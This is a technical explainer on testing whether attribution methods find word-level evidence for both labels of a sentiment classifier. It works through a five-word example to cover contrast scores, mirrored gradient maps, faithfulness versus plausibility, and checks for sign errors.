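# Testing whether attribution methods find evidence for both sides of a sentiment decision

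## What it means to ask for evidence on both sides

An attribution method, also called a saliency method, gives each word of a text a score for its effect on a model's output. People use these methods to find out why a classifier reached a decision. They are often tested on sentiment classification, in which a classifier labels a review as positive or negative. Many reviews contain evidence for both labels. A critic may praise the acting but criticize the plot, and a single list of "important words" then mixes the praise with the criticism. Users can avoid this by asking separately which words support the positive label and which support the negative one.

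The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the contrast score c is the positive logit minus the negative logit, the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−c)), so the two classes are equally likely when c is zero.

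An attribution method needs one such number to explain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) has the tester pick a real-valued score, such as the probability or logit of one class, and hold that class fixed while changing the input. The paper fixes the class that the model predicts, but the same calculation works for the other class. The list of word scores for the fixed class is a map. A rationale is a set of words offered as evidence, without scores, and is usually made by keeping the k highest-scoring words in a map. Below, the factual class is the text's true label and the counterfactual class is the other label.

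### A five-word example

A linear classifier makes the idea concrete, because anyone can read off what each word contributes. The model holds one weight per word and class, and adds up the weights of the words in the text. If it has no intercept (a constant added regardless of the input), the words account for the whole of each logit. Suppose the text is "great acting but dull plot", its writer meant it as a positive review, and the contributions are these invented figures:

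| Word | Contribution to the positive logit | Contribution to the negative logit |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| acting | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| but | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| plot | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The contrast score is 0.5 and the probability of the positive class is 0.622. The model gets the label right, without much to spare.

Each column is a map. The two highest scores for the positive logit belong to "great" and "acting", and the two highest for the negative logit to "dull" and "plot", which is roughly how a person would divide the sentence. The scores are signed, so a word can support one class and count against the other, as "great" does for the positive class. "Acting" and "plot" raise both logits, which is possible because each logit is a score for one class.

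Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, built the same kind of ledger from real data, including IMDB film reviews. He trained linear classifiers and multiplied each word's coefficient by its TF-IDF value, a frequency count that gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents. Words with a positive product support the predicted class, which is not always the true one, and words with a negative product contradict it. A neural network has no such ledger, because the effect of a word like "dull" may depend on a "not" just before it. An attribution method therefore has to estimate a division of credit that the network never computes. Linear models are useful for checking these methods because the right answer is known in advance.

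### Two meanings of "counterfactual explanation"

Researchers use "counterfactual explanation" to mean two different things, which are easy to confuse because both concern the label that the text did not get.

Evidence for a side can mean a set of words already in the text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, define a rationale for any class the user names as a version of the text with most words masked, where the remaining words provide evidence for that class. They call the rationale factual if the class is the true label and counterfactual otherwise. The way people weigh pros and cons motivated their work. Earlier methods made one overall selection, which mixed the support for different outcomes. Chang and colleagues instead train competing networks to pick out the evidence for each label.

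One of their examples is a beer review with a positive label for appearance. The factual rationale includes "frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the counterfactual rationale is "really light body like water". A reader who saw only the second phrase would surely guess a negative review. But in the full text it comes under "m", the reviewer's abbreviation for mouthfeel. The phrase is negative, but it has little to do with how the beer looks, so it isn't evidence against the appearance label.

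The same idea had already appeared in image recognition. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain classifiers whose convolutional layers hold a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern across the picture. Their method starts from y^c, the score for class c before the softmax, and takes its gradient with respect to every position (i, j) of every feature map A^k. The gradient measures how much the class score would change if the grid's value at that position rose slightly. Averaging over all Z positions gives one weight per feature map:

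α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative value to zero. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that raise the score for c.

Selvaraju and colleagues make a counterfactual map by changing only the sign of the gradient. Regions that lower the score for class c then get positive values, while regions that raise it get negative values, which are set to zero. Removing the contents of the remaining regions should make the model more confident in c. The authors support this with two example maps, one for "cat" and one for "dog", rather than a measurement.

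In the five-word example, negating the scores for the positive logit gives −2.0 for "great", −0.6 for "acting", 1.0 for "dull" and −0.4 for "plot". Only "dull" is left after the cut at zero, but the map for the negative logit has three words above zero: "dull", "plot" and "acting". Evidence against the positive class can therefore differ from evidence for the negative class even when there are only two classes. With many classes they can differ more, since a region that lowers the score for "cat" need not raise the score for "dog".

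The other meaning of "counterfactual explanation" is an edited text. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, give the standard definition. For an input x and a classifier f, find the altered text x′ that lies closest to x among those that receive the other label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d is some measure of distance between texts and y′ is the other label. If a classifier labels "I loved the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, the second sentence is a counterfactual edit of the first, and it exposes the influence of the verb.

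A counterfactual rationale and a counterfactual edit may have no words in common. In "great acting but dull plot", the natural rationale for the negative class is "dull plot", but the smallest deletion that makes the model's label negative is "great". Deleting "great" lowers the positive logit to 0 and raises the negative logit to 2.5, so the probability of the positive class falls to about 0.08. No other single deletion flips the label. The edit removes support for the positive class and leaves the words that support the negative class in place.

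McAleese and Keane prefer edits partly because people tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they regard saliency maps as poor at answering such questions. A pair of maps, one for each class, partly meets this objection by showing the evidence for each side, though it does not by itself show which change would reverse the decision. Someone testing an attribution method is testing the counterfactual rationale, and the edit is one tool for doing so.

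### Plausibility and faithfulness

A counterfactual rationale can be judged on plausibility or faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with words or spans that annotators have marked, and faithfulness by altering the input and recording how the model's output changes.

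An attribution can look right to readers without reflecting what the classifier does. Suppose a method uses a dictionary of sentiment words to mark every positive word as evidence for the positive label and every negative word as evidence for the negative label. In "great acting but dull plot", it would mark "great" as positive evidence and "dull" as negative evidence, and most readers would accept both. But the method never uses the classifier, so it would return the same answer for a model that ignored "dull" altogether. Conversely, a faithful map of the positive logit has to give "plot" a score of 0.4, which an annotator looking for praise would count as an error.

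Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to human-provided gold labels in such tests, because a method should explain wrong predictions as readily as right ones. The true label can still decide which class to call factual, but the test must judge faithfulness by the model's behaviour. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation, which they suggest may be the worst case.

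In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) give direct evidence that the two standards rank methods differently on film reviews. They compared ten methods and variants on a classifier trained from BERT, a widely used language model. They explained the true label and used two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the class's probability when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes, did best on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.728 and a sufficiency of −0.015. On token F1, which measures word-by-word overlap with human annotations, it scored 0.428, behind six of the other nine. Their own method, MaRC, which favours connected spans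 of text, had the highest token F1, at 0.473, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.518.

The F1 scores all lie between 0.425 and 0.473, so the ranking on that measure depends on small differences, and Shapley sampling came third on another measure of agreement with people. Brinner and Zarrieß also note that Shapley sampling works much like the two faithfulness measures, which helps explain why it does well on them.

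The gap can be far wider outside sentiment. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a classifier on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and extracted rationales for its predicted labels. On their normalised scales, where higher is better for both measures, MaRC reached 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random word scores. A legal expert read the extracted rationales for ten cases and found that in seven of them, MaRC's rationales neither supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed to reach it. Many were broken snippets, such as stray dates and clauses cut off in the middle. The expert review was small, and court documents differ from film reviews, but the result shows that rationales can score well on faithfulness and still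 make little sense to a competent reader.

Trying to make explanations look more human can also make them less faithful. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten language models edit texts, including film reviews, to flip the models' own predictions. When prompts told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits fell more often within spans that annotators had marked but flipped the prediction less often.

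Different measures of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree with a third common measure. A claim that a method is "faithful" therefore means little unless the tester names the measure.

### The order of work

Testing a method on both sides involves several decisions, and their order matters. The choice of output comes first because a word's score depends on it. For example, "plot" scores 0.4 for the positive logit but −0.2 for the contrast score. The sign comes next, because reversed signs would make "great" look like evidence for the negative label and carry that error into every later test. Choosing among attribution methods is worthwhile only after these two steps. Comparing the resulting rationales with annotations then tests their plausibility,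 and changing the text while recording the model's output tests their faithfulness. Finally, readers who see only the highlighted words can judge which label those words support.

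## Choosing the output to explain, and why the two maps can be mirror images

A neural text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Four standard attribution methods use these embeddings to explain a chosen output S, which could be a probability, a logit or the contrast score. Let x_i be the embedding of word i and x the whole text. The gradient ∇_i S contains the slope of S with respect to each number in x_i.

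| Method | Score of word i |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇_i S(x)‖ |
| Gradient × input | ∇_i S(x) · x_i |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i S(b + α(x − b)) dα |
| Occlusion | S(x) − S(x without word i) |

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Integrated gradients needs a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real text, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Its scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. Occlusion uses no gradients. It removes a word (or replaces its embedding with zeros), runs the classifier again and records the fall in S, which takes one extra run per word.

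A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second slope is larger, so an extra unit of money adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the person put 100 into the first and 1 into the second, the first contributes 105 and the second only 10. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, as the slopes do, while the other three methods estimate contributions.

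### From a list of slopes to one word score

Readers need one score per word, so the tester must reduce several hundred slopes to a single number. Suppose "dull" has the two-number embedding (1, −2), and the gradient of the contrast score at that word is (0.5, 1.5). Gradient × input multiplies the matching numbers to get 0.5 and −3.0, then adds them to get −2.5. The negative score means "dull" counts against the positive class. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient can't be negative. The L1 norm adds the absolute values of the slopes to get 2.0, and the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares to get 1.58.

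*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists six versions of the plain gradient method that differ only in whether they start from the probability or the logit, and whether they reduce the gradient to its L1 norm, its L2 norm or its mean. The mean has a sign, but it can differ from the sign of the word's contribution because the mean ignores the embedding. For "dull", the mean is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.0, although the word lowers the contrast score by 2.5.

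These details can greatly change a map. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which, for the same classifier, "eastwood" has the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under gradient × input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these maps whether it did.

### The mirror identity

With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so p_neg = 1 − p_pos. The constant 1 has no slope, and therefore

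∇_i p_neg = −∇_i p_pos

for every word. Everything else about the two probability maps follows from this line. Gradient × input multiplies both gradients by the same embedding, so each word's score for the negative class is its score for the positive class with the sign flipped. A norm removes the sign, so the two classes get exactly the same map.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the same path for both classes, provided that the tester uses the same baseline. Every gradient on the path has its sign flipped, so the average does too. For occlusion, the constant cancels:

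p_neg(x) − p_neg(x without i) = (1 − p_pos(x)) − (1 − p_pos(x without i)) = −[p_pos(x) − p_pos(x without i)]

The same argument covers Shapley values, which Brinner and Zarrieß estimated by sampling. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists linearity as a defining property of Shapley values, meaning that the values for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of the values for each. A constant output gives every word a value of zero, so the values for 1 − p_pos are the values for p_pos with the signs flipped. Methods that rely on random sampling produce exact mirror images only if the tester uses the same samples for both classes.

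This kind of sign flip is correct, but reversed signs can also come from errors in code or in a method's assumptions, and those need a separate check. Mirroring also does not show that a method works, since random signed numbers assigned to the words and flipped for the other class would produce perfectly mirrored maps.

When other classes take some of the probability, the two maps are only approximately mirror images. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang on a classifier of bird photographs. They chose images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. In maps computed from the probabilities, regions that counted for one of the top two species mostly counted against the other. Maps computed from the logits looked much alike for the two species and differed mainly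 in intensity.

With three or more classes, the gradients of the probabilities still sum to zero, but no two of them have to be opposites. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from readable equations, derives the general rule that a feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds its average effect over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a sentiment classifier also has a neutral label and gives each label a probability of one third. If "striking" adds 1.0 to the positive logit, 0.8 to the negative and −0.5 to the neutral, the average is 0.43. Gradient × input then gives the word 0.19 for the positive probability, 0.12 for the negative and −0.31 for the neutral. A word can therefore support both the positive and negative labels while counting against the neutral one.

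### Four outputs for the same text

In "great acting but dull plot", each word's contrast contribution is its contribution to the positive logit minus its contribution to the negative one. The example's classifier is linear and each word's input is simply 1, so gradient × input on the contrast score returns these contributions exactly. For probabilities and log-probabilities, it multiplies them by a factor that depends on how confident the model is:

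| Word | Contrast score | Positive probability | Negative probability | Log of positive probability | Log of negative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3.0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.13 | −1.87 |
| acting | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2.5 | −0.59 | 0.59 | −0.94 | 1.56 |
| plot | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

For the positive probability, the factor is p_pos × p_neg = 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. For the log of the positive probability, it is p_neg, and for the log of the negative probability, it is −p_pos. The two log-probability maps therefore have opposite signs and different sizes, but the same proportions.

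Because the factor is the same for every word in a text, gradient × input ranks the words identically on the contrast score, the positive probability and its logarithm. A tester who only wants the top two words for each side would choose "great" and "acting" for the positive class and "dull" and "plot" for the negative from any of these outputs.

When the model is confident, the factor becomes very small, which is called saturation. If other words raised the contrast score from 0.5 to 8, the positive probability would be 0.9997 and the factor for probabilities would fall to about 0.0003. The score of "great" would drop from 0.71 to 0.001, although its contribution to the contrast score would still be 3.0. In an extreme example from Cai, an image network identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map from the logit highlighted the animal, but the map from the probability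 did not.

Saturation affects the two log-probabilities unequally. When the model is almost certain that a review is positive, the factor is close to zero for the log of the positive probability and close to −1 for the log of the negative probability. The log-probability of the unlikely class therefore keeps a usable gradient, which helps in finding evidence for the counterfactual class in a text that the model labels correctly and with confidence.

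Some other methods don't scale the whole text by a single factor. Occlusion on log-probabilities gives "great" 2.10 and "dull" −0.43 for the positive class, but −0.90 and 2.07 for the negative. The signs are still opposite, but neither map is a rescaled copy of the other. In a neural network, integrated gradients can produce maps that are even further from mirror images, because both the factor and the gradient change along the path. All of these methods give exact mirror images only when the outputs being explained are the two probabilities themselves, or the contrast score and its negative.

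### Why a word can support both logits

Single logits don't obey the mirror identity, because nothing forces them to add up to a constant. To see what they contain, one can write them as

z_pos = s + c/2 and z_neg = s − c/2

where c is the contrast score and s is the average of the two logits. Each word's contribution splits in the same way:

| Word | Shared part | Half the contrast | Positive logit | Negative logit |
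|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| acting | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.25 | −1.25 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| plot | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A word scores positive for both logits whenever its shared part is larger than half the absolute value of its contrast. "Acting" and "plot" meet this condition (0.50 > 0.10). They raise both logits by nearly the same amount, so they barely affect the decision.

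The shared part has no effect on the decision because the probabilities depend only on c. A developer could therefore add any function of the text to both logits without changing any predictions. If someone rewrote the example's classifier so that the word "but" added 3.0 to each logit, "but" would become the highest-scoring word for both the positive and negative classes, even though the classifier would return the same probabilities for every text as before.

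Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for gradients in general and conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, note that two training runs could therefore produce models that behave identically near a given input but have very different logit gradients, so their logit maps could differ on which features matter most.

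This makes it puzzling that logit maps of ordinary image classifiers usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit may also reflect how typical an input is of its class. They tested this by training networks on small photographs. The gradient maps improved when training made the logits match the distribution of real images more closely, and got worse when it made them match less closely. If something similar holds for text, a large shared part for "acting" may mean only that the word is common in both positive and negative film reviews, which would be information about the model but not evidence for either label.

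There is reason to think that the shared part can be small in trained sentiment models. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared maps of the predicted label's logit with maps of the difference between the two logits on two sets of sentiment texts. They used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The two kinds of map correlated above 0.99 on both datasets. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, the method may already weigh one class against the other.

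The way classifiers learn offers another possible explanation. Lerma and Lucas show that the slope of the usual training loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus 1 for the true class, and the class's probability for any other. If the true label is positive and p_pos is 0.622, the slopes are −0.378 and 0.378. With two classes, the slopes are always equal and opposite, so the loss pushes the logits apart without directly changing their average. A shared part that starts small may then stay small, although changes in earlier layers can still affect it. A tester can check this by adding the two logit maps word by word. Each sum is twice the shared part for that word, so if all the sums are close to zero, the logit maps are mirror images too.

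### What is lost without the sign

The absolute values of the contrast contributions are 3.0 for "great", 2.5 for "dull", and 0.2 for "acting" and "plot". "Great" and "dull" are the top two words for either class, so the rationale for the positive label contains "dull" and the rationale for the negative label contains "great". Switching to single logits doesn't help, because the absolute scores rank "great" first and "dull" second for the positive logit and reverse the order for the negative logit, which selects the same pair.

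Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether a feature is positive or negative evidence. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, met the same limit when they explained why a language model chose one next word over another. They take the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores, which is a contrast score for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Swapping the two words flips every sign in gradient × input, but the gradient norm is the same for "why *barking* and not *crying*?" and "why *crying* and not *barking*?" They left the norm out of their study with human readers, partly because it gives no direction.

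On its own, the norm doesn't indicate which side of the decision a word supports. It may still be good at finding words that matter to the decision, and how well it performs when measured against annotations and model behaviour is a separate question.

If the tester keeps only the positive values, the result depends on when the negative ones are discarded. For "dull", the products behind the contrast score are 0.5 and −3.0 for the positive class, and −0.5 and 3.0 for the negative class. If the tester adds first and then sets negative totals to zero, "dull" scores 0 for the positive class and 2.5 for the negative. If the tester discards negative products before adding, "dull" scores 0.5 and 3.0, and so appears to support both classes, because the −3.0 that should have cancelled the 0.5 has been removed.

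Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, found that this kind of early filtering badly damages image maps. For each photograph, they measured the correlation between the maps for the classes that the network rated most and least likely. A method that responds to the class should give a low correlation. Grad-CAM, which sums its feature maps before removing negative values, scored 0.03. When they took absolute values before summing, the correlation rose to 0.69 at the network's final convolutional layer and to between 0.94 and 0.99 at earlier ones.

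Methods that pass only positive signals backwards through the network did no better. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every layer, had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.44 for ordinary gradients. Its maps traced the visible objects in a photograph whichever class the user asked about. Khakzar and colleagues note that ordinary gradients also produced maps that looked alike for different classes on many images.

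Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, obtained better results by applying the filter only to the final gradients and keeping both halves, with one map of the pixels with positive gradients for the predicted class and another of those with negative gradients. To test the positive map, they blackened pixels from the highest score down and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.26 with absolute gradients to 0.14 for one network on a set of ten ImageNet classes, and from 0.49 to 0.37 for a more accurate network. The test somewhat favours the positive map, because blackening a pixel lowers its value, and a positive gradient marks pixels where a lower value should lower the class score. Llorente and colleagues did not check whether the maps for different classes differed. Their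 results support separating positive from negative gradients, but they don't support methods that discard one kind inside the network.

### What a mirrored pair can show

A signed map of the contrast score shows which words push the decision towards the positive label and which push it towards the negative one. A second map for the other class adds no information, because it can be obtained by reversing the signs in the first.

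The second map is therefore not independent evidence for the second class. If a method wrongly gives "plot" a large positive contrast score, the mirrored map will wrongly show "plot" as strong evidence against the negative label, so agreement between the two maps doesn't show that either is correct. Both rationales are still worth testing, because they come from opposite ends of the same ranking and one end may be accurate while the other is not.

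A mirrored map also can't separate support for one class from opposition to the other. In the example, "dull" lowers the positive logit by 1.0 and raises the negative logit by 1.5. If it instead left the positive logit unchanged and raised the negative logit by 2.5, its contribution to the contrast and the classifier's predictions would be the same. The difference between "bad for positive" and "good for negative" exists only in the shared part of the logits, which doesn't affect the decision. Evidence for the negative label alone has to be defined another way, such as by training a model to select words for each class, as Chang and colleagues did.

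When the two maps are mirror images, selecting a fixed number of words from each can return words that are not evidence for the class. In the phrase "great acting", the words have contrast contributions of 3.0 and 0.2, so they score -3.0 and -0.2 for the negative class. A rule that always picks the top word would return "acting" as evidence for a negative label. The tester should drop words with scores below zero before choosing the top k, and accept that some texts have no evidence for the other side.

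### When to prefer each output

For a two-class sentiment decision, the contrast score is the best default. It leaves out the shared part, so adding the same function to both logits can't change it, and it doesn't saturate when the model is confident. It also avoids Lerma and Lucas's objection to logits, because the probabilities determine it completely: c = log(p_pos/p_neg).

Results from images support removing the shared part. In bird photographs, Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions with positive scores for the second most likely species and blurred the rest. That species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with Grad-CAM maps of the logit and to 0.759 with Grad-CAM maps of the probability, although both kinds of map altered the same number of pixels. The logit maps had apparently included much that also supported the most likely species.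 With only two classes, a Grad-CAM map of the probability, before the cut at zero, equals the map of the contrast score multiplied by p_pos × p_neg, so using the contrast score should bring the same benefit.

The probability is the natural choice when the tester wants to report effects in units readers understand, or to match a test that measures changes in probability. Occlusion then gives the effect directly, as when removing "great" lowers the probability of the positive class by 0.55. Comparing or averaging such scores across texts can be misleading, because the same word will score much lower in a text where the model is nearly certain.

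Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients should explain the logit or the probability. Lerma and Lucas argue that methods of this kind should use probabilities, because the path from the baseline avoids the worst effects of saturation. They support this with algebra and a few example maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports measurements that favor logits.

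 On this benchmark, methods based on integration did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities.

Bastings and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They planted artificial words that fixed the label of some training examples, confirmed that the classifiers had learned to rely on them, and counted how often the planted words ranked highest in each map. Explaining the logit rather than the probability made little difference to gradient norms and gradient × input, as expected when a single factor rescales the whole map. For integrated gradients, the effect depended on the baseline. With BERT and a baseline of mask tokens, the method ranked a single planted word first in 71% of short film-review texts when it explained the logit, and in 48% when it explained the probability. With a baseline of padding tokens, the figures were 79% and 81%.

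The factor p_pos × p_neg is a likely reason. It is 0.25 where the model is undecided and about 0.0003 where the contrast score reaches 8, so integrated gradients on the probability gives far more weight to the undecided part of the path. That part may be half-blank texts unlike anything the model saw in training. Explaining the contrast score instead removes this uneven weighting. The classifiers that Bastings and colleagues tested apply a sigmoid, the two-class form of softmax, to one score per class, so their "logit" plays the same role as the contrast score here.

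Log-probability is suited to connecting a map to the training loss, which for a single example is the negative log-probability of the true class. It is also useful for explaining the counterfactual class when the prediction is confident. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probability in preliminary tests on images and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from ordinary probabilities. Cai adds the logit to the log-probability so that the map doesn't vanish when the model is certain. In a two-class problem, this brings back the shared part, and "acting" would score 0.68 for the positive class and 0.28 for the negative.

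A single logit is the right output to explain when the question is what raises one class's score, regardless of the other's. It is also safer in classifiers that give each label an independent yes-or-no probability, as some do when a review can have several labels. Adding the same amount to every logit changes these classifiers' predictions, so the part the logits share is not arbitrary, and a word that supports two labels may make both more likely.

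## Checking that the sign is right

A word that supports a class can get a negative score for three reasons. The tester may have explained the wrong quantity, such as the score of the other class. The method may use a gradient that is negative at the input text even though the word as a whole raises the score. Or two methods may measure different quantities, and each gives the right sign for its own. The first is a mistake and the easiest to find, so it makes sense to rule it out first.

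### Errors of convention

Shanklin and colleagues require the explained score to rise with support for the explained output. Ordinary code can break this rule without any warning.

Many two-class classifiers have only one output, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of the class coded as 1. If that class is positive, the gradient always measures support for the positive label, even when the tester wants the evidence for a negative review's true label. Brinner and Zarrieß handled this in their film-review experiments by summing the scores across a word's embedding and negating the total if the target label was 0. Their norm-based variants didn't need this step because a norm is never negative.

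Forgetting to negate the scores for negative reviews would turn each of their rationales into a list of the review's most favourable words. The rationales for positive reviews would still be correct, so the average result on a balanced dataset would look like a mediocre method rather than a bug. Reporting results separately for positive and negative reviews makes the error visible.

Code written for training often computes the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score. The loss falls as the true class becomes more probable, so words that support the true class get negative attributions. For "great acting but dull plot", whose true label is positive, gradient × input on the loss gives "great" −1.13 and "dull" 0.94.

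Mixing up label codes can also reverse the sign, since one dataset may store positive as 1 and another as 0. If the mix-up affects only the explanation step, the classifier's accuracy stays the same, so checking accuracy won't reveal the error. With occlusion, subtracting the original and occluded outputs in the wrong order also reverses the sign.

Scores from correct code can still be misread when papers use different reference points. *TRACE* (2026), which studies how models use evidence in sound recordings, always explains the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, so a negative score means "towards no" whatever the model answers. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), a positive score means that a token (a word or piece of a word) pushes the model towards the answer it gave, and a negative score means that the token pushes it away from that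 answer, whichever it was. For sentiment, a map of the contrast score follows the first convention and a map of the predicted label follows the second, so the two have opposite signs on every text that the model labels negative.

### A check with one-word texts

Most of these errors show up in two very short texts. The tester gives the classifier the single word "great", then the single word "dull", and runs the same explanation code on both. In the linear example, "great" alone has a contrast score of 3.0 and a positive probability of 0.95. "Dull" alone has a contrast score of −2.5 and a positive probability of 0.08. If the code is meant to return support for the positive class, the two signs together suggest what has happened:

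| Score of "great" | Score of "dull" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| + | − | The scores show support for the positive class, as intended |
| − | + | The label codes are swapped, or a subtraction runs the wrong way |
| + | + | The scores follow each text's own label, or the method discards the sign |
| − | − | The scores come from the loss for each text's own label |

Testing "great" alone would not be enough, because the first and third rows give it the same sign.

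Integrated gradients allows a stricter check because its scores must add up to the classifier's output for the text minus its output for the baseline. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) recommends this property, completeness, as a sanity check. In a one-word text, the word's score must equal the whole difference. The tester can run the classifier on the word and on the baseline, subtract the second output from the first, and compare the result with the score.

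The special markers that models such as BERT add to every text can distort the comparison, because they receive part of the total attribution unless the baseline keeps them unchanged. A classifier that favours one label on the blank baseline can also distort it. If the contrast score were 4 for the baseline and 3 for "great", integrated gradients would correctly give "great" −1. The tester should therefore also record the output for the baseline, and use words with strong sentiment.

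*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides larger tests of the same kind. It pairs artificial datasets with hand-built networks, so the correct score for each feature is known. In one pair, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, some features add the same amount to every logit and so should get no credit. The benchmark exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, so such checks are worth running on borrowed code as well as one's own.

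*AttributionLab* (2023) also uses artificial settings. It compares positive scores with the features known to count for the output, and negative scores with the features known to count against it. It then repeats the comparison ignoring sign. A map with every sign reversed would fail the separate comparisons, but its result on the combined one would not change, so only the separate comparisons can reveal a sign error.

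### Gradients that point the wrong way

A method can pass the one-word check and still give the wrong sign in a longer text. Suppose the contrast score depends on a word through

f(a) = 4a − 3a²

where a is 0 when the word is absent and 1 when it is present. Values in between stand for a faded version of the word's embedding, which no real text contains but which a network can still process.

The word raises the score by 1, since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. But the slope is 4 − 6a, which equals −2 at a = 1, so gradient × input gives −2 × 1 = −2, which has the wrong sign for the effect of the word's presence. This happens because f rises to 1.33 at a = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at a = 1, and the gradient at a = 1 reflects only the end of that fall. The gradient correctly shows that slightly more of the word would lower the score, but it doesn't measure what the word has contributed.

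Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope over the whole path. The slope falls steadily from 4 to −2, so its average is 1, which matches the effect of removing the word.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and too few steps can bring back the wrong sign. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' rule, m steps give 1 − 3/m in this example. One step gives −2, the same as gradient × input. Two steps give −0.5, three give 0, and fifty, the number Brinner and Zarrieß used, give 0.94. The tester can catch the problem by checking that the scores add up to f(1) − f(0).

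The scores of real networks do level off, which makes the final gradient unreliable. Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened thirty photographs from black to their normal appearance and recorded an image network's score for the top class of each. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too. Choosing the contrast score therefore removes the saturation caused by softmax, but not saturation inside the network.

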